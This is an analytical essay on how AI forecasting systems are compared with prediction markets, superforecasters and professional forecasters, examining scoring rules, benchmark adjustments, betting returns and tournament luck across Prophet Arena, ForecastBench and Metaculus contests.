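The weighted Brier score is not a proper scoring rule, so forecasters can improve their expected score by misstating their beliefs. Let $\pi$ be the share of questions that resolve Yes. For an event with a true chance of $q$, a forecast of $p$ has an expected penalty proportional to

$$\frac{q}{\pi}(1-p)^2 + \frac{1-q}{1-\pi}\,p^2,$$

which is smallest at

$$p = \frac{q/\pi}{q/\pi + (1-q)/(1-\pi)}.$$

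If an event's true chance equals the base rate ($q = \pi$), the best forecast is 50%. With a base rate of 26%, the best forecast is 24% for an event with a 10% chance and 74% for one with a 50% chance. Someone who knew only the base rate would score 0.31 by honestly forecasting 26% every time and 0.25 by forecasting 50%.

The weighted score therefore rewards forecasts that are too high, as the market's were on average, which may explain some of the market's win. The score would have been proper if the researchers had first converted both sides' forecasts with the formula above. The reversed questions are a better reason to doubt PaLM 2 than the weighted score, because they used the same events and the same proper scoring rule.

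### Prophet Arena: three metrics on the same forecasts

Yang and colleagues built Prophet Arena, a benchmark that takes its questions from Kalshi, an American exchange where people bet real money. Their 2025 results cover 1,367 events, 76% of them in sports. An event can contain many yes-or-no markets, such as one for each team that might win a championship. All the models received the same news reports and the current market prices, so some of their accuracy may come from copying the price.

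The table compares the market with OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Average return is the payout for each dollar bet, so 1 is break-even. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, which the paper does not give for calibration error.

| | Brier score | Calibration error | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 0.187 ± 0.006 | 0.069 | 0.899 ± 0.043 |
| GPT-5 | 0.184 ± 0.006 | 0.042 | 0.943 ± 0.042 |
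| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 ± 0.006 | 0.041 | 0.909 ± 0.101 |

GPT-5 beat the market on all three metrics. Claude Sonnet 4 did worse than the market on the Brier score but better on calibration and return. The intervals for the Brier score and return overlap, so these results don't firmly establish whether the models or the market did better on either metric.

A formula that Allan Murphy published in 1973 helps to explain how a forecaster can have better calibration and a worse Brier score. Sort $N$ forecasts into bins, and let bin $k$ contain $n_k$ forecasts with an average of $\bar p_k$, of which a share $\bar o_k$ came true. With $\bar o$ as the overall base rate, the Brier score is approximately

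$$\bar o(1-\bar o) + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(\bar p_k-\bar o_k)^2 - \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(\bar o_k-\bar o)^2.$$

The first term is the same for everyone who answers the same questions. The second measures poor calibration, and the third, called resolution, measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen often from events that happen rarely. Claude Sonnet 4 was better calibrated than the market, so its worse Brier score suggests it had less resolution. This inference is rough, because the benchmark's Brier score gives each event equal weight while its calibration error pools all the markets.

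Yang and colleagues argue that calibration matters most to people who want to avoid large losses. In one of their examples, a forecaster says only 0% or 100% and is nearly always right. Another says only 0% or 67%, and is perfectly calibrated but has a much worse Brier score. Someone who stakes all their money on each of the first forecaster's predictions will eventually lose everything, whereas the second forecaster's 67% would lead them to hedge.

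But if the first forecaster is right 99% of the time, the bettor can read 100% as 99% and 0% as 1%. Poor calibration is easy to correct this way with a long enough track record, but no such adjustment can add information the forecasts lack. The market's higher calibration error is therefore a less serious weakness than a worse Brier score would be.

The comparison also depends on when the models make their forecasts. In Prophet Arena, models make a new forecast each time half of the remaining time before the outcome has passed. Several leading models beat the market long before an event was decided, but the market overtook them as the outcome approached. Traders react quickly to breaking news, and some markets stay open during a match. Yang and colleagues exclude forecasts from the last three hours because they want to test reasoning rather than access to live information. This is sensible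 for their purpose, but it leaves out the period when the market does best.

The mix of topics also affects the comparison. On an earlier set of 816 events, Claude Sonnet 4 was slightly behind the market, with a Brier score of 0.190 against 0.188. On a subset of 152 events, split equally among sports, entertainment, politics and other topics, it was slightly ahead, at 0.148 against 0.149. Both of these gaps are far too small to mean much. GPT-5's lead over the market grew from 0.009 on the full set to 0.021 on the subset.

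### How a worse forecast can make money

To calculate the average return, Yang and colleagues simulate a $1 bet in every market. They bet on Yes if the model's forecast is above the market price and on No if it is below. If the price is 50 cents, forecasts of 51% and 99% lead to the same bet.

A Yes contract bought at price $q$ gains $1-q$ if the event happens and loses $q$ if it does not. A user whose threshold for acting is $q$ loses the same amounts, $1-q$ from a miss and $q$ from a false alarm. The return therefore measures each forecast at one threshold, the market price, while the Brier score averages over all thresholds.

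In Yang and colleagues' example, an event has a true chance of 60% and the market price is 50 cents.

| Forecast | Expected Brier score | Bet | Expected payout per $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.2625 | No | $0.80 |
| 0.90 | 0.33 | Yes | $1.20 |

The forecast of 0.45 is closer to the truth but loses money because it is on the wrong side of the price, while the forecast of 0.90 makes money despite being badly overconfident. The market price has an expected Brier score of 0.25, which is better than that of either forecast.

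Under Prophet Arena's betting rule, a forecaster who agrees exactly with the market price always buys Yes. The market's return of 0.899 is therefore probably what someone would get by buying Yes in every market, and a higher return is not evidence that a model forecasts better than the market. Breaking even is a better standard, and none of the 23 models and model variants met it. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest return, at 0.982 ± 0.093. GPT-4o had the second-highest return but ranked only 16th on the Brier score.

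The other reason is that a few long shots can have a large effect. University of Chicago's *Breaking New Ground in Machine Learning and AI* describes a football match for which the model o3-mini gave Toronto a 30% chance of winning while the market gave it 11%. Toronto won, and the bet paid nine times the stake, enough to cover eight losing bets of the same size. One such win is weak evidence that 30% was a better estimate than 11%.

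### Bet size and profit

Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, show how profit and forecasting scores are related. Their result covers every proper scoring rule, and for the Brier score it takes one line. If a forecaster with probability $p$ buys $2(p-q)$ Yes contracts at price $q$, or No contracts when that number is negative, the profit is

$$2(p-q)(y-q) = \left[(q-y)^2-(p-y)^2\right] + (p-q)^2,$$

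where $y$ is again the outcome, 1 or 0. The part in square brackets is the forecaster's lead over the market on the Brier score. The last term is the squared disagreement between the forecaster and the market, which is never negative.

Before trading costs, anyone who beats the market on the Brier score makes money by betting this way. A forecaster who loses on the Brier score can also make money if their forecast is far enough from the market's. In the example above, the forecast of 0.90 has a Brier score 0.08 worse than the market's, but the squared disagreement is 0.16, so the expected profit is 0.08. The forecast of 0.45 is too close to the market's to make up for its worse score.

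Gu and colleagues, several of whom also worked on Prophet Arena, applied this to 94,453 newer forecasts on Kalshi and Polymarket, another large exchange. Of the 18 combinations of model and prompt they tested, five beat the market on the Brier score by a statistically significant margin, a clearer success than any in the 2025 results. The table shows three of those five and one version of GPT-5.5 that did not beat the market. The last two rows are calculated from the differences the paper reports between betting strategies.

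| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier lead over the market | +0.0076 | +0.0039 | +0.0033 | −0.0059 |
| Return, bets proportional to disagreement | +38.9% | +29.0% | +26.7% | +16.8% |
| Return, equal bets in every market | +8.6% | +2.2% | +4.3% | +3.8% |
| Return, one bet per event on the largest disagreement | +8.8% | −19.3% | −13.2% | −3.5% |

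GPT-5.5 had a worse Brier score than the market, though the difference was not statistically significant. Trading on its forecasts would still have returned 16.8%. This return combines a loss of 15.4 percentage points from its worse score with a gain of 32.2 points from its disagreement with the market.

The size of the bets mattered as much as the forecasts. Claude Fable 5's forecasts would have earned 29% with one betting strategy and lost 19% with another. With the Kelly criterion, a formula for sizing bets, many models would have lost everything. The formula assumes the forecast is exactly right, so a single overconfident forecast can cause a ruinous bet.

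The returns are also simulated. They account for the gap between buying and selling prices but assume that the bets would not have moved those prices, so a large trader would have earned less.

### Trading with real money

Gu and colleagues also let Gemini 3 Pro trade on Kalshi for 26 days in April and May 2026. The model supplied the probabilities, and the researchers' formula set the size of each bet. The starting budget grew from $200 to $360.67, a gain of 80%. Without the three best and three worst trades, the gain was 24%. The researchers describe this as a test of whether the method could stay profitable after real trading costs, and the sample is too small to show much more.

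A few months earlier, the same model, Gemini 3 Pro, had lost 30.5% on the same exchange. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March, and all six lost between 16.0% and 30.8%. The models chose their own bets from a fixed list of markets every 15 to 45 minutes. In the later experiment, the model made forecasts every two hours, and the researchers had excluded types of question on which language models do poorly. The period, markets and budget also differed, so we cannot tell which change mattered most. But the model's forecasting ability can hardly explain the difference between losing 30% and gaining 80%.

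The six models also traded on Polymarket for the last four weeks and lost an average of only 1.1%. They could search the whole exchange, which may have helped them find better bets. They may also have lost less because they traded less. One model made no trades, and another made only 18. The share of winning bets was a poor guide to profit. Grok 4.20 won 71.4% of its settled bets on Polymarket and lost 1.85% of its money, while GLM-4.7 won 10.5% and lost 0.09%.

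Nechepurenko and Shuvalov object to using profit to measure forecasting because profit also depends on timing, bet size and appetite for risk, so a trader can increase it without making better forecasts.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports claims of much larger profits. One founder of a forecasting company said that its AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Another said that its AI was beating the stock market by 25%. The article presents both claims as credible but cites no audited accounts, and founders whose systems lost money have less reason to publicize their results.

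Even if both claims are true, they are mostly about a different skill. The article attributes such profits partly to speed, diligence and the number of markets an AI can cover. A person who earns 10% on five $1,000 bets a week makes $500, while a program that earns 2% on 500 $1,000 bets makes $10,000. The first founder did not expect to repeat the result, because the AI had already taken most of the easy money on Kalshi. The same company's AI was 40th in that summer's Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament, when the article appeared.

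The founder also said that other people's AI systems were starting to compete for the same profits. As more of them trade, the market price becomes a less purely human baseline. In 2026 the price reflects trades by both people and AI systems, so a model that fails to beat it may be losing partly to other models.

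## ForecastBench and the claim of parity with superforecasters

ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, compares language models with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026 the institute announced that AI systems had probably matched the superforecasters. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores come from a single exercise two years earlier. The AI systems have since answered different questions, so the claim of parity depends on how the institute makes the two sets of scores comparable.

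### The questions and the 39 superforecasters

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses two kinds of yes-or-no question. Market questions, such as whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030, come from four forecasting platforms, including Metaculus and Polymarket. Dataset questions, such as whether a swimmer would still hold a world record a month later, come from a program that fills in templates with regularly updated data from sources such as Wikipedia and the US Federal Reserve. Forecasters make one forecast for each market question and up to eight for each dataset question, the latter for dates between a week and ten years away. The overall score is the plain average of a forecaster's scores on the two kinds of question.

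In July 2024, 39 superforecasters spent nine days on 200 of these questions. Each first answered 20 questions alone. From about halfway through, they could see one another's forecasts, discuss them and answer more questions. Each question received at least three forecasts, with an average of eight, and the researchers scored the median forecast.

The AI models answered the same questions as the human forecasters in that round, so their scores can be compared directly. The superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.096. The median of 500 members of the public scored 0.121, and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122.

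The near tie between Claude and the public depended on how the researchers weighted the questions. Claude did better on dataset questions (0.138 against 0.153), and the public did better on market questions (0.089 against 0.107). Because there were 422 dataset forecasts and only 76 market forecasts, Claude would have beaten the public by 0.133 to 0.143 if every forecast had counted equally. The superforecasters led on both kinds of question, so they would have come first under any weighting.

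### Comparing scores on different questions

*How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the forecaster's Brier score, because Brier scores from different sets of questions are not directly comparable. For market questions, the difficulty is the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due. If the price is 0.7, a forecaster says 0.8 and the event happens, the adjusted score is 0.04 − 0.09 = −0.05. A negative score means the forecaster beat the market.

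Dataset questions have no market price. For these, the researchers use a two-way fixed effects model, which splits the score of forecaster $i$ on question $j$ into three parts:

$$b_{ij} = a_i + d_j + e_{ij}.$$

Here $a_i$ is the forecaster's general level of error, $d_j$ is the question's difficulty and $e_{ij}$ is whatever remains. Models that took part in several rounds connect the early questions to the later ones. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters had no questions in common, so their relative performance is "fully extrapolated through intermediate models".

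The method for market questions does not need that chain, but it assumes that a forecaster's lead over the market is the same on easy and hard questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a reanalysis posted in August, found that this is false for the average entry, which does better relative to the market when the market is unsure. Correcting for the superforecasters' mix of questions hardly affects the human comparison, though. It moved their adjusted score from −0.0173 to −0.0179, slightly in their favour.

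The leaderboard then converts the scores to the Brier Index, a scale from 0 to 100 that *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, introduced in March 2026. The index is $(1-\sqrt{\text{score}})\times 100$. Someone who always says 50% gets 50, and a perfect forecaster gets 100. A person who gave 70% to every event that happened and 30% to every event that did not would get 70, so an index of 70 does not mean that someone was right 70% of the time.

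The square root makes the index an improper scoring rule, since with a single question it reduces to the absolute error. Two readers pointed this out, and the institute corrected its post. The flaw matters little in practice because ForecastBench uses hundreds of questions, and with as few as ten independent ones, the forecast that scores best is already very close to what the forecaster believes. The leaderboard order is also unchanged, because the institute averages the scores before taking the root.

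The institute predicted when the best models would match the superforecasters by extending a straight line through the models' scores. The new scale moved the predicted date from March 2027 to May 2027, because a straight line in Brier scores is a curve on the Brier Index.

### No significant difference is weaker than equivalence

The institute's announcement came well before either date. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several entries were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters on the main leaderboard, which allows web searches, custom training and combinations of models. The best entry, from the company Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41. Two entries from xAI had p-values of 0.16 and 0.15, and one from Google DeepMind had 0.14. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market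 questions. On a preliminary leaderboard that covers only dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above them.

A p-value of 0.41 means that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur by chance 41% of the time. The data therefore give little reason to think the two differ, but they may not be good evidence of equality either, because a small or noisy test can miss real differences. On a benchmark with ten questions, nearly everyone would be statistically indistinguishable from a superforecaster. A p-value of 0.14 is, if anything, weak evidence that the superforecasters are better.

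To show equivalence, researchers must choose in advance the largest difference they would consider unimportant, then show that the plausible range for the true difference lies within that margin. The Google mammography study used a one-sided version of this approach, testing whether its system was worse than the radiologists by more than five percentage points. The institute's July post does not set a margin.

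On market questions, Cassi's adjusted score was −0.0220 and the superforecasters' was −0.0173. Dominus's 95% confidence intervals run from −0.0403 to −0.0055 for Cassi and from −0.0354 to −0.0016 for the superforecasters. If the errors are independent, the true difference could be anywhere from Cassi being roughly 0.029 better to 0.020 worse. The results therefore don't rule out a human lead on market questions as large as the overall lead in October 2025, when GPT-4.5 was 0.020 behind the superforecasters and Bastani and colleagues concluded that superforecasters still outperformed every model.

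Suppose parity means a difference of no more than 0.01. To have an 80% chance of demonstrating that two equally good forecasters are equivalent, each side would need about 13 times as many resolved market questions as it has now. For the superforecasters, that means about 750 questions instead of 57.

In its post, the institute warns that the intervals overlap substantially, that scores may change as more questions resolve, and that the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. Some later writing is less cautious. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, still explains that parity here means "statistically indistinguishable", but Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, cites the post as evidence that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance".

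### What copying the market would score

The question sets include the platform's price from ten days before the forecasts are due. Entrants in the main competition can use this price, and some models relied almost entirely on it. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given, and it submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. Bastani and colleagues say this is why GPT-4.5 led the AI models on market questions in October 2025, ahead of several newer ones.

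Dominus calculated what a forecaster would score by submitting the displayed price unchanged. These are the index values for market questions in August 2026:

| Forecaster | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| Institute's own model runs, no price shown | 51.5 |
| The same runs with the price shown | 68.1 |
| Displayed price, unchanged | 70.93 |
| Market price on the due date, unchanged | 72.26 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
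| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

Without the market price, the institute's own runs scored barely better than a forecaster who always answers 50%. Seeing the price raised their score by more than 16 points, but they would have scored higher still by repeating it. Of the 273 leaderboard entries, 204 scored no higher than repeating the displayed price would have.

Dominus also tested each of the 527 entries that had at least 50 resolved market questions. With so many tests, a few entries will seem to beat the market by luck, so Dominus applied a correction that limits the expected share of false findings to 5%. After the correction, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market price and none were significantly better.

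The 442 systems lost to the price on the due date. Dominus slightly misdescribes this as the price they were "handed", which was ten days older and somewhat less accurate (a Brier score of 0.0843 against 0.0767, on 3,175 questions). Fewer than 442 would probably be significantly worse than the older price. The due-date price is still a reasonable standard for systems with web access, since they can look it up.

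Without the correction, two entries beat the market, Cassi's (p=0.004) and the superforecasters' (p=0.017). Dominus argues that the correction is unnecessary for these two because other people had singled them out three weeks earlier. That is a good argument for the superforecasters, who have been the benchmark's human baseline since 2024, but a poor one for Cassi, which the institute singled out for scoring well on questions that are also in Dominus's data. The best of several hundred entries has usually had some luck. A respondent to a survey that Good Judgment discusses in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* made a similar point, that with enough evaluations "eventually one will fall under this mark by chance".

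It is fair for an AI system to use the market price, because the superforecasters saw it too, and one wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right". In *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds describe how an earlier version of Cassi's system compared its finished forecast with the market price and prompted a language model to reconsider if the two were far apart. This improved its score by nearly 0.01.

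An entry's distance from 50 is a poor measure of its own forecasting skill, and its distance from the price is a much better one. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, a 2026 preprint from Vaticinus Research, examines 25 rounds of ForecastBench up to 2026 and concludes that leading models contributed almost nothing beyond the price, while the superforecasters contributed at least ten times as much. Cassi's score suggests that a system built for forecasting can do better than the models on their own.

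### How the human score fell while the forecasts stayed the same

The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although nobody had changed a forecast. It fell because of a constant in the formula. After subtracting the market's error on each question, the institute adds back the market's average error over all resolved questions, so that the result looks like an ordinary Brier score. That average rose by 37% over the four months, as more questions resolved that the market had predicted badly.

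| | 9 April | 10 August |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' error minus the market's | −0.0173 | −0.0173 |
| Market's average error, added to every score | 0.0561 | 0.0769 |
| Sum | 0.0388 | 0.0596 |
| Superforecasters' index | 80.3 | 75.6 |
| Index of the due-date price | 76.3 | 72.3 |

On any one day, the constant is the same for everybody, so it cannot change who is ahead. Cassi first overtook the superforecasters on market questions on 29 June, and the falling index was not the reason. But comparing index values from different dates is misleading. The best AI entry scored 75.8 in April and Cassi scored 76.6 in August, an apparent gain of less than one point. With the August constant, April's best entry would have scored about 71.8, so the real gain was nearly five points.

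The constant also affects how large a gap looks as a percentage. In *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, published in April, Good Judgment converted the two index values to Brier scores of 0.039 and 0.059 and concluded that the best AI's error was about 50% larger than the superforecasters'. With the August constant, the same forecasts would make it about 33% larger. The difference between the adjusted scores is about 0.02 with either constant, which makes it the better number to quote.

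### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but several of its complaints are sound. The most important is that the human baseline has not been updated since July 2024. People's forecasting ability has probably not changed much in two years, and the bigger problem is the lack of questions shared by the human forecasters and newer models. The institute acknowledges that its extrapolation becomes less reliable over time. Superforecasters in 2026 can also use AI, which the 2024 baseline does not reflect.

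Researchers could avoid the extrapolation by giving a new system the old questions. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, lists one such test, in which the AI scored 0.108 and the superforecasters' median scored 0.111 on two rounds that had already resolved. But the answers are now public and may reach the system through its training data or a search engine. The reviewers do not trust the results they examined to prove that any bot equals a superforecaster, and they recommend live tournaments. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found no significant difference between professionals and bots answering the same questions in one such tournament.

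Good Judgment also complains that the superforecasters worked "largely alone", with little chance to update, although teamwork and updating are central to how they normally forecast. This is only partly accurate, since they could read one another's reasoning and discuss it in the second half of the exercise. But they had nine days, and they could not revise a forecast months later when the news changed. The AI systems do not revise their submitted forecasts either, so the rule treats both equally, but it excludes the later updating that Good Judgment's clients pay for.

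A third complaint is about the questions. The institute values market questions because they often require judgement about unusual events, but its July examples included whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo. Good Judgment regards questions like this as dataset questions "in market clothing". Developers can also prepare for the real dataset questions because the templates are now public, whereas the superforecasters could not do so in 2024.

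ForecastBench contains only yes-or-no questions, while most of Good Judgment's work involves several possible outcomes or a range of numbers. Conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a market crash, may also be harder for AI. Alexander reports that the institute tested models on these about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse. Experts he spoke to thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on these questions.

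Good Judgment cites a *Financial Times* test of forecasts about US interest rates as better evidence. It says the AI system matched the market but relied heavily on market data, while superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Its main example is September 2025, when superforecasters put the chance of a rate cut at 100% and the market put it in the low 90s. The cut happened, but one correct forecast is very little evidence. Compared with a forecast of 92%, a forecast of 100% improves the Brier score by 0.006 if the event happens and worsens it by 0.154 if it doesn't. Forecasting 100% therefore gives a better average score only if such events happen more than 96% of the time.

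The institute plans to survey superforecasters again in autumn 2026. If AI systems answer the same questions, the survey would replace the extrapolation with a direct comparison. The institute does not seem to have published results yet, since Alexander, who had recently talked to people there, was still citing the July post on 19 November. Good Judgment expects a second round in the same format to "merely reset the clock", and wants an open competition in which both sides keep updating their forecasts on questions chosen by decision-makers.

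### One system against the median of a crowd

Other critics think the benchmark unfairly favors the humans. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* objected that the benchmark compares a single model with a group's median forecast, which is usually more accurate than the forecasts of individual members. The reader suggested comparing one model with one superforecaster, or a crowd of models with a crowd of people.

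The advantage of a group is easiest to calculate for an average. If several people give forecasts $p_i$ with an average of $\bar p$, and the outcome is $y$, then

$$(\bar p-y)^2 = \text{average of }(p_i-y)^2 \;-\; \text{average of }(p_i-\bar p)^2.$$

When a group's forecast is the mean of its members' forecasts, its squared error equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their forecasts, which measures how much they disagree. If two people forecast 0.6 and 0.9 and the event happens, their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.01, an average of 0.085. The mean forecast of 0.75 has a squared error of only 0.0625. The formula doesn't hold exactly for the median, but using the median usually brings a similar benefit.

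In early 2026, the best AI systems scored 0.017 worse than the superforecasters' median forecast. Pooling alone would account for that gap if the superforecasters' forecasts on a question typically had a standard deviation of 0.13 and taking the median improved the score as much as averaging would. In that case, the best systems would already have matched a typical individual superforecaster. The institute could check this because it collected each person's forecasts, but each person answered too few questions for a precise result.

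The objection is weaker for the systems now at the top, because they pool forecasts too. The xAI entry that Bastani and colleagues describe averaged eight forecasts from one model, and Cassi's entry combined forecasts from two models. Repeated forecasts from the same model probably share many mistakes, so averaging them helps less than averaging forecasts from eight people.

Good Judgment's complaint about the size of the group supports the opposite conclusion, because a median of about eight understates what it can deliver. It normally assigns at least 16 superforecasters to a question, combines their answers with structured methods, and has a separate team challenge them. The benchmark's human score therefore probably overstates the accuracy of one superforecaster and understates that of the best team. Whether an AI system should have to match the individual or the team depends on what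 its users would do without it. Hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, according to Alexander, so for most questions the realistic alternative is one person's judgement or no forecast.

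## Metaculus tournaments: individuals, teams and professional forecasters

ForecastBench has to compare AI systems with forecasts that people made in 2024, whereas on the forecasting platform Metaculus, people and AI systems answer the same questions at about the same time. In summer 2026, two Metaculus contests gave different impressions of whether AI or humans were ahead. AI systems finished first and second in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament with weekly batches of questions and $5,000 in prizes in its current edition, according to Metaculus. In FutureEval, a separate series for testing forecasting bots, a team of ten professional forecasters finished 0.26 points per question ahead of a team of the ten best bots. Wilson gives a two-sided p-value of 0.935 for that lead, so it could easily be due to chance.

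Both contests build on the log score. They differ in who competes, how long a forecast counts and how the scores are combined.

### Peer scores and team scores

Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines the log score without the minus sign, so higher is better. The peer score is the average difference between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's on the same question, multiplied by 100. If forecaster $i$ is one of $n$ and gave probability $p_i$ to what actually happened, then

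$$\text{peer}_i = 100\left(\ln p_i - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\ln p_j\right).$$

A hard question lowers everyone's log score, and subtracting the other forecasters' average log score removes most of that effect. The peer scores on any question add up to zero.

To compare two teams, Metaculus first combines each team's forecasts into one. It uses the median of the members' probabilities for yes-or-no questions, a rescaled median for multiple-choice questions, and the average of their distributions for numeric questions. With only two competitors, the peer score becomes a head-to-head score, $100\ln(p_{\text{bots}}/p_{\text{pros}})$, which is negative when the professionals did better.

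Suppose three bots and three professionals forecast the same event.

| | Probability of Yes | Peer score if Yes | Peer score if No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot A | 60% | −29 | +90 |
| Bot B | 70% | −11 | +56 |
| Bot C | 95% | +26 | −159 |
| Professional A | 75% | −3 | +34 |
| Professional B | 80% | +5 | +7 |
| Professional C | 85% | +12 | −27 |

If the event happens, Bot C has the best individual score, but the professionals win as a team. The professionals' median forecast is 80% and the bots' is 70%, so the bot team's head-to-head score is $100\ln(0.70/0.80) = -13$. If the event doesn't happen, the bot team wins by 41 points, and Bot C has the worst individual score.

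If the true chance is 80%, Bot C will come first four times out of five, but its average score will be −11, against +5 for Professional B. Overconfidence loses points in the long run but can win a short contest. Metaculus describes its tournament scoring as "essentially proper" when there are enough independent questions. That applies to entrants trying to maximize their points, but someone who cares only about first place may still gain by gambling.

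### Coverage and updating

An entrant's rank in a Metaculus tournament depends on the sum of their peer scores, each averaged over the whole time its question was open. A forecast counts from the moment the entrant makes it until they change it. Entrants score zero for the time before their first forecast and for any question they skip.

If the question above stays open for ten days, resolves Yes at the end, and Bot C joins only for the last three days, Bot C's score falls from 26 to 8. Professional C, who had the best forecast for the first seven days, wins with 16. A forecaster who is nearly certain of the right answer can therefore lose to one who was roughly right earlier.

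A Cup total rewards diligence as well as judgement. De Neufville, who works with the forecasting company Preseen, describes how its agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one Cup question and monitored Vatican newsletters for another. Few people would do that much research for every question all summer. This thoroughness is an advantage for anyone who needs current forecasts, but it doesn't show that the agent would judge better than a person who had read the same documents.

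FutureEval mostly removes the reward for updating a forecast, because it scores only the one in place when the question closes. In the spring 2026 round, the professionals had three days for each question. The bots answered during the last hour and a half and could not see the professionals' forecasts.

FutureEval's ranking of individuals also adds up scores, so it still depends on participation. In spring, one of Preseen's bots answered 71 of the 99 questions that the professionals also faced and averaged 23.2 points, more than six of the ten professionals. By total score, however, it came 15th, and nine of the ten professionals beat every bot. There is a good reason to use totals, because a high average on fewer questions is more likely to be luck. The 95% confidence interval for this bot's average ran from 11 to 35.

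### The winner of a short tournament

A Cup has about 50 questions, according to Astral Codex Ten. Eclibra's *Mantic обошла 676 суперпрогнозистов. Что это значит для прогнозов на 10 лет* (2026), an article written by an AI agent, reports that the summer edition had about 60 questions and 676 human entrants, and that the London company Mantic won.

On 20 August, Mantic's system had been fifth. In the standings de Neufville published, a bot called laertes led with 661 points, followed by two people and then the systems from Cassi AI and Mantic, with 557 and 533. Mantic was 128 points behind the leader. One question can produce a gap that large if one forecaster gives 90% to what happens and the other gives it 25% for as long as the question is open.

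Luck also inflates the winner's score, and the effect grows with the number of entrants. Suppose 50 equally skilled forecasters answer 60 questions each, and luck moves their score on each question by a standard deviation of 30 points, roughly what the spring FutureEval results imply for the best professional. Their totals then have a standard deviation of about 230, and the highest of the 50 will on average be about 520 points above the mean. The winner would look far better than the rest but would have no expected lead on new questions.

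Luck is unlikely to explain the leaders' whole margin, because actual entrants differ in skill and Cup scores probably vary less, since they are averaged over time. But luck could easily determine the leaders' order. Five of the top ten on 20 August were AI systems. If the final order of those ten had been random, AI systems would have taken the top two places 22% of the time.

Repeated success is better evidence than one win, and the systems from Preseen, Mantic and Cassi AI are clearly strong. Preseen's AI came third in the spring Cup, behind two people, and all three companies had systems among the six best bots in FutureEval that spring. But on the 99 questions that the professionals also answered, Mantic's bot ranked 19th, below all ten of them. It may have improved by the summer, but the Cup result isn't evidence that it overtook the professionals, because beating a large open field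 is a different test from beating them.

After the spring Cup, when people held the top two places, Astral Codex Ten called the contest between humans and AI "a statistical dead heat". The summer Cup reversed the order, but its result fits the same description. Alexander's claim that AI forecasters "equal or beat" top humans also rests on the Cup. "Equal" is defensible, but one Cup is too short to support "beat". De Neufville's comparison of these tournaments to exhibition matches seems about right.

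### Ten professionals against ten bots

FutureEval guards against overrating bots that were selected partly through luck. Metaculus picks the top ten bots by their results on questions that the professionals do not answer, then compares the teams on the remaining questions. Good luck in the first set doesn't make a bot more likely to be lucky in the second. The hypothetical comparison of 15 eye specialists lacked this safeguard.

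The professionals have finished ahead in all six rounds. The last column of the table converts the average score into the probability the bots would have given the actual outcome if the professionals had always given it 70%.

| Round | Bot team's score | 95% confidence interval | Bots' equivalent of 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 62.5% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 64.0% |
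| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 58.6% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 57.3% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 69.1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.0 | 69.8% |

The summer interval is estimated from the published p-value. The professionals' lead was statistically significant in the first, third and fourth rounds. Bots did not visibly gain on the professionals until 2026. There was no comparison in the second half of 2025, so it is unclear from this series whether the bots improved suddenly or gradually.

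The summer gap is smaller than the spring gap, but it is weaker evidence that the teams are equal. The spring interval excludes a professional lead of more than about 5 points per question, while the summer interval includes leads of more than 6. Wilson finds no significant change in the gap between the two rounds (p=0.784), and neither round was a test of equivalence.

The result of the spring round also depends on the metric. The professionals scored better on 64% of the 99 questions. If each question had been a coin toss, a split this lopsided would occur only about 1% of the time. The professionals are therefore clear winners by number of questions won, but the two sides nearly tie on average log score because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

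Slightly bolder forecasts could produce this pattern. For example, when one team gives an event a 95% chance and the other gives it 90%, the bolder team gains 5 points if the event happens and loses 69 if it doesn't. If such events happen between 50% and 93% of the time, the bolder team wins most of the questions but falls behind on points. It is unclear whether the professionals were bolder. The average score is the better guide for someone acting on the forecasts, because it accounts for how wrong each side was.

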